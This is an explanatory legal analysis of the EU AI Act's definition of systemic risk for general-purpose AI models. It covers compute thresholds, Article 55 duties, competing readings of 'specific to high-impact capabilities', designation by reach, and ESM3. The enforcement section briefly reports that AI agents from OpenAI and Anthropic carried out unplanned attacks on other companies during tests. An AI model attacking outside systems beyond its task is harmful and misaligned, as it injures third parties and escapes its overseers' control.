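# Defining systemic risk from general-purpose AI models: only the risks of the most advanced models, or known risks of smaller ones too?

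## The EU rules and the question they leave open

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have begun to apply in stages since then. Most of it covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, and the duties for a system depend largely on its use. One chapter covers the models inside such products. It sets basic duties for every company that supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and further duties for companies whose models are classed as "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk, but people disagree about how far the definition extends. Some think it covers only dangers specific to the newest and most capable models. Others would also count known dangers of smaller or older models if the damage is large enough.

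### General-purpose models and floating-point operations

A model is the trained part of an AI product. In a chatbot, the model produces the text, while the website, filters and stored conversations belong to the wider system. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the legal definition in point 63. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and other companies can build it into many products. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping that have not yet reached the market.

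The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a number that companies can check: as a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a single multiplication, on floating-point numbers, the form in which computers usually store numbers with a fractional part. Training a model takes a vast number of these operations, and their total measures how much calculation went into the model, not how fast the computers ran or how good the result was. The total is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of training examples, so it rises when a developer builds a larger model or trains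 the same model on more data. According to the guidelines, 10^23 operations is typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large body of training data.

The Commission calls this count "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and its examples show why. A model trained with 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold, is not general-purpose if it was trained only to transcribe speech. A model below the threshold can be general-purpose if it is broadly capable.

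The law presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training compute exceeds a much higher threshold, 10^25 operations. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, an earlier set of questions and answers from the European Commission, puts the cost of training at that level at tens of millions of euros.

### Why the Act has two tiers

The basic tier exists because companies build products on models they did not train and need to learn what those models can and cannot do, partly to meet their own legal duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the requirements for every provider, meaning any company or other body that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market under its own name. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Those outside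 the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from some of these requirements.

The second tier has a different ground, the scale of the harm that some models could do. Recital 97, one of the numbered explanations at the head of the Act, refers in the online edition AI Act Documents to the "potential significantly negative effects" of models with systemic risk. For these models the open-source exemptions fall away. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which may be before training has even started. They then take on four further duties, set out in AI Act Documents' *Article 55*:

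- to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), so as to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
- to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level", including their sources, whether these arise from the model's development, its release or its use;
- to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, together with possible corrective measures;
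- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack.

In the Commission's view, risk assessment and mitigation last for the model's whole life, starting with the large training run that gives it its general abilities.

The dispute over the definition mainly affects the first two duties, because those duties concern systemic risks. The duty to report incidents applies when a serious incident occurs. Under Article 3(49), serious incidents involving AI systems include a death, serious harm to property, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and the guidelines apply the same list to models. A provider in the second tier could therefore have to report a kind of incident that it never had to assess in advance as a systemic risk.

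### The definition and its three elements

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard rises as the leading models improve, and the Commission expressly rejects a fixed level in its guidelines. The definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), has three elements.

The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". This is the specificity requirement, and most of the disagreement is about what "specific" means.

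The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", which covers more than commerce. The impact may come from the models' reach, meaning how widely people use them, directly or through other products. It may also come from "negative effects" that have already occurred or can reasonably be foreseen, whether they fall on society as a whole, on fundamental rights, on public security, or on safety or public health.

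The closing words require something "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer of a model, through the companies that build it into their products, to the people who use those products. A fault in the model can turn up in every product that relies on it, whereas a fault in one recruitment program affects only that program's customers. The closing words could apply to the risk or only to the "negative effects" just before them. If they apply to the risk, they are the third element.

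The Act's definition of risk, in Article 3(2), applies to all three elements. It combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent, milder injury can both be serious risks. An old model with many millions of users could well meet the second and third elements, but it is much less clear whether its risks could ever meet the first.

### What the Commission can enforce

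The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could decide from the start which models belonged in the systemic-risk class, but it could not penalise providers for neglecting their duties until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems, including systems used in employment, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

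The Commission can now demand information from a provider, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the "first tool of choice", to be tried before the formal powers. But on 11 September 2026, after OpenAI's software agents had been involved in a series of security incidents, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

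The AI Office also had 38 additional staff at the start of enforcement, according to McNeil (2026), *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, adds that those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one about safety, security and outside evaluation, the other about copyright and summaries of training data, which went to more than 30 companies. The Commission did not name the recipients at first. A later Swiss news report, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic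 wegen KI-Angriffen*, identified OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had made unplanned attacks on other companies during tests.

A provider that leaves a risk out of its assessment because it thinks the risk falls outside the definition of "systemic risk" in Article 3(65) may now have to defend that judgement to a regulator that can fine it.

### One word for two decisions

People often speak of "the threshold for systemic risk", and the phrase runs together two decisions that the Act keeps apart.

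One decision, under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, is whether a model as a whole belongs to the class of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model belongs if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above the compute threshold, or if the Commission designates it because it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of such a model.

For the other decision, the provider of a model in the class has to work out which risks Article 55 requires it to assess and mitigate. The number of training operations cannot settle this. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations. The company knows that it must notify the Commission and that it has Article 55 duties unless it can rebut the presumption, but not whether those duties cover help with biological weapons, invented medical advice, prejudice in job references, or all of them.

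Either decision can change without the other. If the Commission raised the compute threshold, fewer models would enter the class automatically, but the risks to assess would be the same. If it interpreted systemic risk more broadly, companies with models already in the class would have more to assess, but no new models would be added.

The two are not fully independent, though, because both depend on the concept of high-impact capabilities. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider may argue that its model presents no systemic risk by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities, since systemic risks are "specific to" those capabilities. The guidelines also allow for the exceptional case of a model that has such capabilities but presents no systemic risk. A provider cannot make that case by pointing to its own safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards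 still poses the risks they are meant to contain.

### The two positions

The frontier-only definition of systemic risk covers only risks particular to the most advanced models. The inclusive definition also covers known risks of less advanced models, when those risks cause damage at systemic scale or foreseeably could.

A hypothetical case shows how the two definitions differ. A language model was among the best when it was released. Newer models have long since overtaken it, but it is cheap and reliable, and companies in many EU countries have built it into recruitment and tenant-screening software. It tends to describe applicants with certain surnames less favourably than others with the same record. Under the frontier-only definition, this is not a systemic risk, however many applicants it affects, because the fault does not depend on the most advanced capabilities. Under the inclusive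 definition, it can be one if it harms enough people seriously enough. *Recital 110* of the AI Act is relevant because it includes the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among the possible effects of systemic risks, and describes those risks as increasing with both a model's capabilities and its reach.

This example involves both decisions. For the old model, someone has to decide whether it belongs in the class, because its provider has no Article 55 duties if it does not. If the same company's newest model, which is plainly in the class, has inherited the habit, the question is whether the company must treat the prejudice as a systemic risk or may leave it to other law.

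### Which texts bind

The sources on this question differ in legal weight. The Act's articles bind providers and the Commission. Its recitals help readers interpret the articles but create no duties.

The 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission says most providers of the most advanced models have signed it. The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the Code, and may count adherence in their favour when it sets a fine. Providers that don't sign must show by other adequate means that they meet the same legal duties, and can expect more requests for information. The Code's Safety and Security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess, but this does not amend Article 3(65). While the Code was still in draft, the Commission stated that defining the Act's key concepts was not one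 of the Code's tasks.

The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers either. They set out the interpretation of the Act on which the Commission will base its enforcement, so providers have good practical reason to follow them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority, and only when a case comes before it.

Until then the Commission's reading matters most in practice, but its wording has varied. The European Commission's guidelines describe systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models", while the Act says "specific to the high-impact capabilities". The Commission's earlier questions and answers were broader, saying that the risks could come from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact", and that some models below the threshold could pose them through reach alone. An undated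 fact page, the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, assigns the second tier to the "most advanced/impactful models". When enforcement began, the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gave the Code's four risks as examples of large-scale risk and added "threats to fundamental rights".

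## Three readings of "specific to high-impact capabilities"

The compromise text from EU negotiators' December 2023 political deal on the AI Act already contained the specificity requirement. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, analysed the text a month later and listed the difficulty of matching systemic risks to highly capable models among the deal's open problems. Lawmakers kept the requirement in the final Act but did not define "specific".

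Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish three ways to read it:

- On the category reading, a risk is specific only if less advanced models do not pose that kind of risk at all.
- On the level reading, less advanced models may pose the same kind of risk, but its probability times its severity must be significantly higher in the most advanced models.
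- On the presence reading, the risk has to arise from capabilities that the most advanced models have, and it does not matter whether other models have them too.

A risk that passes any of these tests must still meet the rest of the definition, including a significant impact on the Union market.

### An example with invented numbers

Take an older model and a frontier model, and suppose that both could help someone build a weapon and both could make the screening of job applicants unfair. The figures below are invented, not estimates. Probability is the chance of harm within a year, severity is a score on an arbitrary scale, and the risk is one multiplied by the other. (Multiplication is the common way to combine the two, not a rule of Article 3(2).)

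Weapons assistance has a severity of 10,000. Its probability is 0.1% with the older model and 1% with the frontier model. Biased screening has a severity of 1,000, but its probability is 90% whichever model the employer uses.

| Invented risk | Older model | Frontier model | Category reading | Level reading | Presence reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons assistance | 0.1% × 10,000 = 10 | 1% × 10,000 = 100 | Not specific | Specific | Specific |
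| Biased screening | 90% × 1,000 = 900 | 90% × 1,000 = 900 | Not specific | Not specific | Specific |

The level reading includes weapons assistance, at 100, but excludes biased screening, at 900, because it is based on how much risk the frontier model adds, which is 90 points for weapons and none for screening. Hacker and colleagues accept that a risk that is roughly the same in both kinds of model does not count, "even if the risk level itself is high in absolute terms".

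If the frontier model instead raises the probability of biased screening from 90% to 99%, the risk goes from 900 to 990, again an increase of 90 points. The two increases are equal in points, but the screening risk has grown by a tenth while the other risk has grown tenfold. Under the level reading, whether the screening risk is now "significantly higher" depends on whether one measures the increase in points or as a ratio, and the Act does not settle that.

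The added risk also depends on which model is used for comparison. If a third model is just behind the frontier and has a 0.9% chance of weapons assistance, its risk is 90, and the frontier model adds only 10 points. A provider could compare its new model with last month's best competitor and find little difference, while a regulator could compare it with a model from three years ago and find a large one.

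### The category reading

The everyday meaning of "specific" favours this reading. A disease specific to cattle, for example, does not occur in sheep. The guidelines can also seem to support it, because in paragraph 5 the European Commission describes systemic risks as specific to "the most advanced" models.

But the results are hard to accept. Hacker and colleagues point out that older models already pose familiar risks, such as support for cyberattacks, disinformation and discrimination campaigns, and bioterrorism. The category reading could therefore exclude all of them. In the example, the frontier model's 1% chance of weapons assistance falls outside the definition because the older model already has a 0.1% chance. Providers of the most capable models would have almost nothing to assess under Article 55, and the Court of Justice generally avoids interpretations that leave a provision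 without practical effect.

Recital 110 also counts against the category reading, because "increase with model capabilities" would be an odd way to describe risks that weaker models do not pose at all. The recital's text on AI Act Documents also lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and offensive cyber capabilities as needing attention, and the category reading would exclude these.

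A defender of the category reading could reply that the kinds of risk should be described more narrowly. Older models may give some help with weapons, but perhaps none of them can guide a beginner through every step of making a pathogen. If that counts as its own kind of risk, it is specific to the frontier. This reply saves the reading but makes it unpredictable, because the Act sets no level of detail for these descriptions and the answer depends on who writes them. A provider that wants to leave a risk out will describe it broadly ("help with weapons"), and a regulator that wants to include it will describe it narrowly.

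### The level reading

Hacker and colleagues reach the level reading in a similar way. They suggest that the concrete way a risk unfolds in the most advanced models has to be specific, and they measure this with the Act's own definition of risk, which combines probability and severity. If that combination is significantly higher than in less advanced models, one may assume that the risk is specific. In their example, both old and new models may pose chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks, but such a risk qualifies if a frontier model gives attackers significantly more help.

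They rely on Article 3(2) and Recital 110. Article 3(2) is the weaker support. It establishes that risk can be greater or smaller, so amounts of risk can be compared, but it does not show what "specific" means. Someone who holds the presence reading can also agree that risk varies in amount.

Recital 110 helps more, because comparing stronger and weaker models can reveal a risk that increases with capability. However, according to the same sentence, systemic risks also increase with reach. An older model with a hundred million users could easily do more total harm than a frontier model that only a few companies are allowed to use. If the comparison accounted for each model's actual reach, the older model might turn out to be riskier, and the risk would then not be specific to the frontier.

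Comparing the models at equal reach avoids this problem. Article 3(65) supports this approach, because it ties specificity to capabilities and mentions reach only in the second element, as a source of impact on the Union market. Since the Commission disregards safeguards when it classifies a model, the comparison should, for consistency, also exclude them. The level reading then becomes a fairly demanding technical test, because someone has to estimate what two models would do with the same kind and number of users and no safeguards.

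The particular harms the recital lists are harder to reconcile with the level reading. Its opening list includes false and discriminatory content, and a later passage adds "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies", along with disinformation and damage to privacy. The later passage carries less weight because it reports what "international approaches" have so far identified, a qualification the opening list lacks. The recital also makes systemic risks depend on a model's reliability and fairness, which are not unique to the leading models.

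The level reading is compatible with most of this, because the recital names kinds of risk and the level reading concerns amounts. Disinformation would qualify if the most advanced models made it significantly more persuasive or easier to automate, and discrimination would qualify if greater capability made it worse. But the level reading excludes a prejudice that is equally strong in every model. Recital 110 contains no such exclusion. The exclusion comes entirely from the word "specific" in Article 3(65), and the recital alone cannot remove it, since a recital cannot cancel a condition in an article.

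### The presence reading

On the presence reading, "high-impact capabilities" can include ordinary abilities, such as producing text or images, if the most advanced models have them. Hacker and colleagues note that a much broader range of risks could then be systemic, including large-scale discrimination and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

The wording of the definition gives the presence reading some support. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to capabilities, not to a group of models. Article 3(64) defines those capabilities as ones that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, so several models can share them. The list of harms in Recital 110 also fits this reading better than the other two.

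Hacker and colleagues give three reasons for rejecting this reading anyway. The Code of Practice lists narrower capabilities, such as those useful for cyber offence. Paragraphs 34 and 35 of the Commission's guidelines assume that high-impact capabilities are particular to the most advanced models and exclude generic abilities. Article 51 links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which makes sense only if the term refers to advanced performance.

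These reasons differ considerably in strength. The Code was not meant to define the Act's concepts, so its list is little more than evidence of how the drafters understood the law. The guidelines deserve more weight, but paragraphs 34 and 35 are less explicit than the three authors suggest. Paragraph 34 only lets a provider contest the presumption of high-impact capabilities, and paragraph 35 lists the evidence it should submit, such as benchmark results, the number of parameters and expected tool use. Neither mentions text production or any other generic ability. Paragraph 38 supports their point better, because there the European Commission treats having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst the 'most advanced models'".

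Article 51 is the strongest of the three and is legally binding. If the ability to write fluent text were enough, every general-purpose language model would have high-impact capabilities, and nobody would need a benchmark or a compute threshold to identify them. The specificity requirement would also exclude almost nothing, which is the opposite of the problem with the category reading.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* reproduces another passage that points the same way. It says that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". Yet under the same sentence, a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", so reach can substitute for capability.

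### Two uses of "impact"

The Act uses the word "impact" for two different things. Karathanasis (2025), in *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, argues that the terms "high-impact" and "significant impact" are unclear and partly redundant, which can cause confusion about the source of a risk and the extent of its effect on the internal market. He finds that the definition allows two interpretations, both with difficulties.

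The definitions support his reading. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the leading models, not by the effects a model has had, so a model that nobody has used yet can have them. "Significant impact", in Article 3(65), refers to effects on the Union market, which an old model with many users can produce. Under Article 3(65) a risk needs both, whereas under Recital 111 a model needs only one or the other. Someone who reads the two passages quickly could easily conclude that a large effect makes a capability "high-impact", and so mistakenly include the screening example in the definition.

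Karathanasis worries mainly that providers will exploit the ambiguity. A provider could admit that a risk is significant but deny that it is "systemic", or argue that it does not fit neatly into any of the Code's categories. He also assesses the Code's classification of risks against five factors: market impact, societal impact, both together, propagation, and dependence on context. None of the five measures whether a risk is greater in the most advanced models, so a classification could do well on all of them without addressing the specificity requirement.

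### Can the Commission's statements be reconciled?

The European Commission's earlier questions and answers are broader than its guidelines and exist in two versions. The first, written in late 2024 shortly after the first draft of the Code, gave three examples of systemic risk: lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons, problems controlling autonomous models, and "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale". The Commission also said that models below the state of the art might pose such risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps.

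In a revised version published after the third draft of the Code in March 2025, the European Commission kept the sentence about models below the state of the art but dropped discrimination and disinformation from the examples. It did not explain the change. The timing suggests a link to the third draft, which had just moved discrimination and other fundamental-rights risks to an optional list, according to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group. But a risk can still count as systemic without being listed as an example, and in August 2026 the Commission again mentioned threats to fundamental rights.

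The guidelines of July 2025 came between these statements. Much of the apparent conflict with the questions and answers disappears once one distinguishes a model's training compute from its capabilities. A model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations may match the most advanced models because its developer used better methods or because scaffolding lets it do more. It then has high-impact capabilities even though the legal presumption does not apply to it, and its risks can be specific to those capabilities. Consistent with this, the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the guidelines that designation is for models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold.

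The earlier questions and answers conflict with the guidelines on reach. Under the questions and answers, a very popular model can pose systemic risks even if it is well behind the most advanced ones, but under paragraph 34 of the guidelines it cannot, because a model without high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risks. The Commission's general FAQ on the Act does not resolve the conflict. It attributes systemic risks to "powerful AI models that are widely used", without indicating whether power or wide use alone would be enough.

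Paragraph 45 of the guidelines repeats the words "capabilities or an impact" from the Act's rule on designation, and paragraph 42 allows the Commission to designate a model even after accepting its provider's argument that it presents no systemic risks. If the Commission designated, purely for its impact, a model that is not among the most advanced, the provider would have to assess systemic risks that, by the reasoning of paragraph 34, the model cannot have.

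Designating only models with equivalent capabilities would avoid this result, but then the words "or an impact" would have no effect. Accepting that some systemic risks come from reach would also avoid it, but would mean that paragraph 34 is too sweeping. The guidelines better indicate what the Commission will enforce, but they don't fully describe what the Act allows.

### Does the level reading prevail?

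Hacker and colleagues conclude that the level reading prevails in law, although they would prefer a definition that does not depend on how advanced a model is. That preference makes their conclusion harder to dismiss as advocacy. They also have good reason to reject the category reading, because it would exclude the risks that the lawmakers named.

However, their case against the presence reading is incomplete. All three of their reasons are for reading "capabilities" in the law as advanced capabilities, not everyday ones. One can accept that and keep the rest of the presence reading. On this narrower version, a risk is specific if it arises from an advanced capability, even if other models pose the same risk to the same degree. The level reading, by contrast, requires the risk to differ from what other models pose.

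The phrase "result from particularly high capabilities" in Recital 111 is about causes, so it fits this version at least as well as the level reading. Paragraph 34 of the guidelines is compatible with both. The Code's drafters may also have thought in terms of causes. CDT read the third draft as relying on a "cause-and-effect relationship" between high-impact capabilities and systemic risks, and objected to this as a narrow interpretation of the Act because it moved fundamental-rights risks off the main list.

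If the prejudice comes from the training data and is equally strong in old and new models, biased screening fails the tests set by both the level reading and the causal version, so CDT's complaint applies to both.

The choice does matter when a dangerous ability spreads. If older and cheaper models in the invented example catch up until their chance of weapons assistance is also 1%, the risk is 100 in every model. On the level reading, the risk is then no longer specific to the frontier, so the provider of the most capable model could drop it from its list of systemic risks, even though no model has become safer and more people have access to the help. On the causal version, the provider must keep assessing the risk, because in its model the risk still arises from an advanced capability. Hacker and colleagues criticise a related effect, in which a model loses its classification when newer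 ones overtake it, even though its risks have not changed. They treat this as a fault in the Act, not as a reason to doubt their reading of it.

The texts support part of their conclusion better than the rest. Article 3(65), Article 51 and the guidelines all require some connection with advanced capabilities. A risk without one will be hard to fit within the current definition, except perhaps through the words "or an impact" in Article 51. It is much less certain that the connection must be a measurable increase over weaker models. The level reading is reasonable, and the best of the three as Hacker and colleagues formulate them, but no article states it and the Commission has not expressly adopted it.

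Adopting the level reading would not end the uncertainty. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act uses systemic risk as a stand-in for what nobody yet knows about general-purpose models, and that it leaves key decisions about what the concept covers to the providers. He also observes that the Act classifies a model as either posing systemic risk or not. The level reading would make that yes-or-no classification depend on a matter of degree. The provider, whose duties depend on the answer, would be the first to decide how large an increase is significant and which older model to compare with.

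## Which models carry the duties: compute, capability and reach

How "specific" is read matters only to companies whose models are in the systemic-risk class. Under Article 51, a model enters the class through its capabilities or by designation. The compute threshold brings in most large new models without a case-by-case argument. Whether an older or smaller model enters depends almost entirely on designation.

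### How capability became a number

Article 51(1)(a) calls for evaluating high-impact capabilities with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which developers compare models. The Act names no benchmark or passing score, and the only figure in Article 51 is 10^25 operations. The Act leaves benchmarks and passing scores to delegated acts, which the Commission adopts on its own unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

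One Nvidia A100, a processor for AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would therefore take about 53,000 A100s, and more in practice, since processors rarely run at full speed for long.

They defend compute as an "initial filter" for finding models that deserve a closer look, though they call it an imperfect proxy for risk. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the processors, can check it. They also argue that more capable models should attract more users, so a compute threshold partly captures reach as well. But an old, cheap model built into thousands of products can reach many users without being especially capable.

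Under Recital 111, the compute count includes the main training run, synthetic data generation (having a model write training examples) and fine-tuning (further training after the main run). Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^24 operations on the main run, 1.5 × 10^24 on synthetic data and 0.5 × 10^24 on fine-tuning. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the model exceeds the 10^25 threshold even though no single step does.

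Heim and Koessler would have counted only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total compute. But they also report that later improvements can raise a model's abilities as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations could then perform like an unimproved model trained with 2 × 10^25 and still be under the threshold.

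If such a model matches the most advanced models, Article 51(1)(a) classifies it as a model with systemic risk, and its provider has the Article 55 duties from that moment. But the European Commission states in its guidelines that, until a delegated act adds other indicators, only compute can trigger the duty to notify. The Commission may therefore never learn of the model unless it investigates on its own initiative.

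### Notification and the right to contest

Providers should estimate the total training compute before they start the main training run. Under the guidelines, a provider whose estimate exceeds 10^25 should give the figure to two significant digits (for example, 2.3 × 10^25) and describe how it made the estimate. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to keep tracking the compute it actually uses, because later training can take the model over the threshold.

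Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) think developers typically know one to three weeks before the main training run that they will cross the compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds*, their external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that a notification at that stage may be of little help in assessing risk because the model is still untrained.

Article 52 of the AI Act allows a provider to argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks. The guidelines make this hard because the provider must produce evidence that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, so a provider has an easier case for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than for one trained with 8 × 10^25.

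Before the Commission rejects a provider's arguments, it shows the provider a draft of the decision and lets it respond. The provider's duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, though it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. This procedure can exempt a model that was trained with an enormous amount of compute but has mediocre capabilities.

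### Designation and the Annex XIII criteria

The Commission can designate a model in two situations. In the first, a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model that has high-impact capabilities. The duties then apply from the moment the model met that condition, and the Commission may also fine the provider. In the second, the Commission finds that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to high-impact capabilities, and the duties start only when it informs the provider. The Commission may act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

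For a finding of equivalence, the Commission has to consider seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data;
- (c) the compute used for training, or substitutes for it such as cost, time or energy use;
- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each kind;
- (e) benchmark results and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, its autonomy and the tools it can use;
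- (f) whether it has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach;
- (g) the number of registered end users.

Under criterion (f), the Act presumes that a model has a high impact if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption applies to only one of the seven criteria and does not by itself put the model in the class. The Act gives no figure for end users.

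*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another external study for the Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. It excludes people who only read the model's output or receive a decision based on it, since otherwise every internet user would be within reach of the major models. That makes sense for measurement, but it means that the reach of the old model in recruitment software includes the recruiters and not the applicants, who bear the harm when the model describes them unfairly.

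Many businesses also use models through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one company's software call another company's model. One API customer may serve a million people. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that every company through which many people use a model report its monthly user numbers, and that the regulator add them up. This would include small companies and those that only host someone else's model. They expect the numbers to matter only when a model has millions of users, and they leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

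Heim and Koessler also see a use for user numbers alongside compute, to catch the most widely used models. A company can learn from its training plan that its next model will be in the class, but it can't learn this from user numbers, because nobody has them before release.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Commission's guidelines, the accompanying questions and answers, and its online edition of Article 52 explain designation but don't name any model it has designated. A claim that the Commission has designated a well-known model needs to be supported by a published decision, because large models normally enter the class through the compute presumption, without designation.

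If the Commission designates a model for equivalent capabilities or impact, its provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the model was designated mainly for its reach, losing most of its users would presumably be such a reason.

### Can the Commission designate a model for its reach alone?

Suppose the old recruitment model has 40,000 registered business users in the EU. That is four times the threshold in criterion (f), but the model no longer matches the leading models at anything.

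The argument against designating it starts from Article 3(65), which requires a systemic risk to be specific to a model's capabilities, not its reach. Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model "as presenting systemic risks", so a model that cannot present such a risk cannot be designated. Under Article 51(1)(b), the impact must be equivalent "to those set out in point (a)". Point (a) sets out only capabilities, so the phrase makes better sense if it refers to the impact a model has because its capabilities are high. Recital 111 supports this reading by attributing systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities".

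However, this reading gives the words "or an impact" little or no effect. The presumption about 10,000 business users in Annex XIII would be strange if reach could never decide whether a model is designated. The sentence of Recital 111 that mentions high capabilities also gives reach as an alternative ground. An old model could have as large an impact as a new one, and the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the guidelines that it can designate a model whose "capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models".

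Another argument for designation rests on the structure of the Act. Article 51 sets its own conditions for the systemic-risk class, and a model that meets any of them "shall be classified" in it. On this view, nobody has to show separately that the model poses a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65).

But the same difficulty then arises under Article 55. The provider of the recruitment model would have to assess its systemic risks, and on the level reading it could reply that prejudice against certain surnames is not one of them. The provider would still have to report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, and it would lose any open-source exemptions, but none of this would address the prejudice that prompted the designation.

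Recital 111 provides for "an overall assessment" of the criteria, so one compromise is that reach could make up for a moderate shortfall in capability without replacing capability altogether. A model slightly less capable than the most advanced ones might then qualify if it had a hundred million users, while a much weaker model with as many users would not. Röttger and colleagues make a similar proposal, with reach as one criterion among others, but claim only that it "may have a legal basis". The European Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in designation, which suggests that a single criterion can sometimes settle the decision. But both are capabilities, so this doesn't show that reach could do the same.

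The compromise is the easiest position to defend in court, because it keeps the link to capability and still gives the words "or an impact" some effect. It would probably not cover the recruitment model.

### The protein model ESM3

ESM3 raises a different problem because its advanced ability is in one narrow field, and few people outside biology would use it. The company EvolutionaryScale offers it for work on proteins. A user enters part of what is known about a protein, such as its amino acid chain, three-dimensional shape or function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. Scientists can design new proteins this way.

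Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, worry that the same ability could help someone make a biological weapon. They divide the path to an attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They admit that these judgements are subjective and not based on measurements, and they cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk.

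They put ESM3's training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of the compute threshold. ESM3 could therefore enter the class only by designation, unless its provider accepted that it already has high-impact capabilities. But they attribute the figure to the smallest of three versions, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. This is probably a mistake. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying parameters by units of training data and then by six. With the 771 billion units they report, the small version comes to about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, some 165 times less than the published figure. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, comes to about 4.5 × 10^23, which is much closer.

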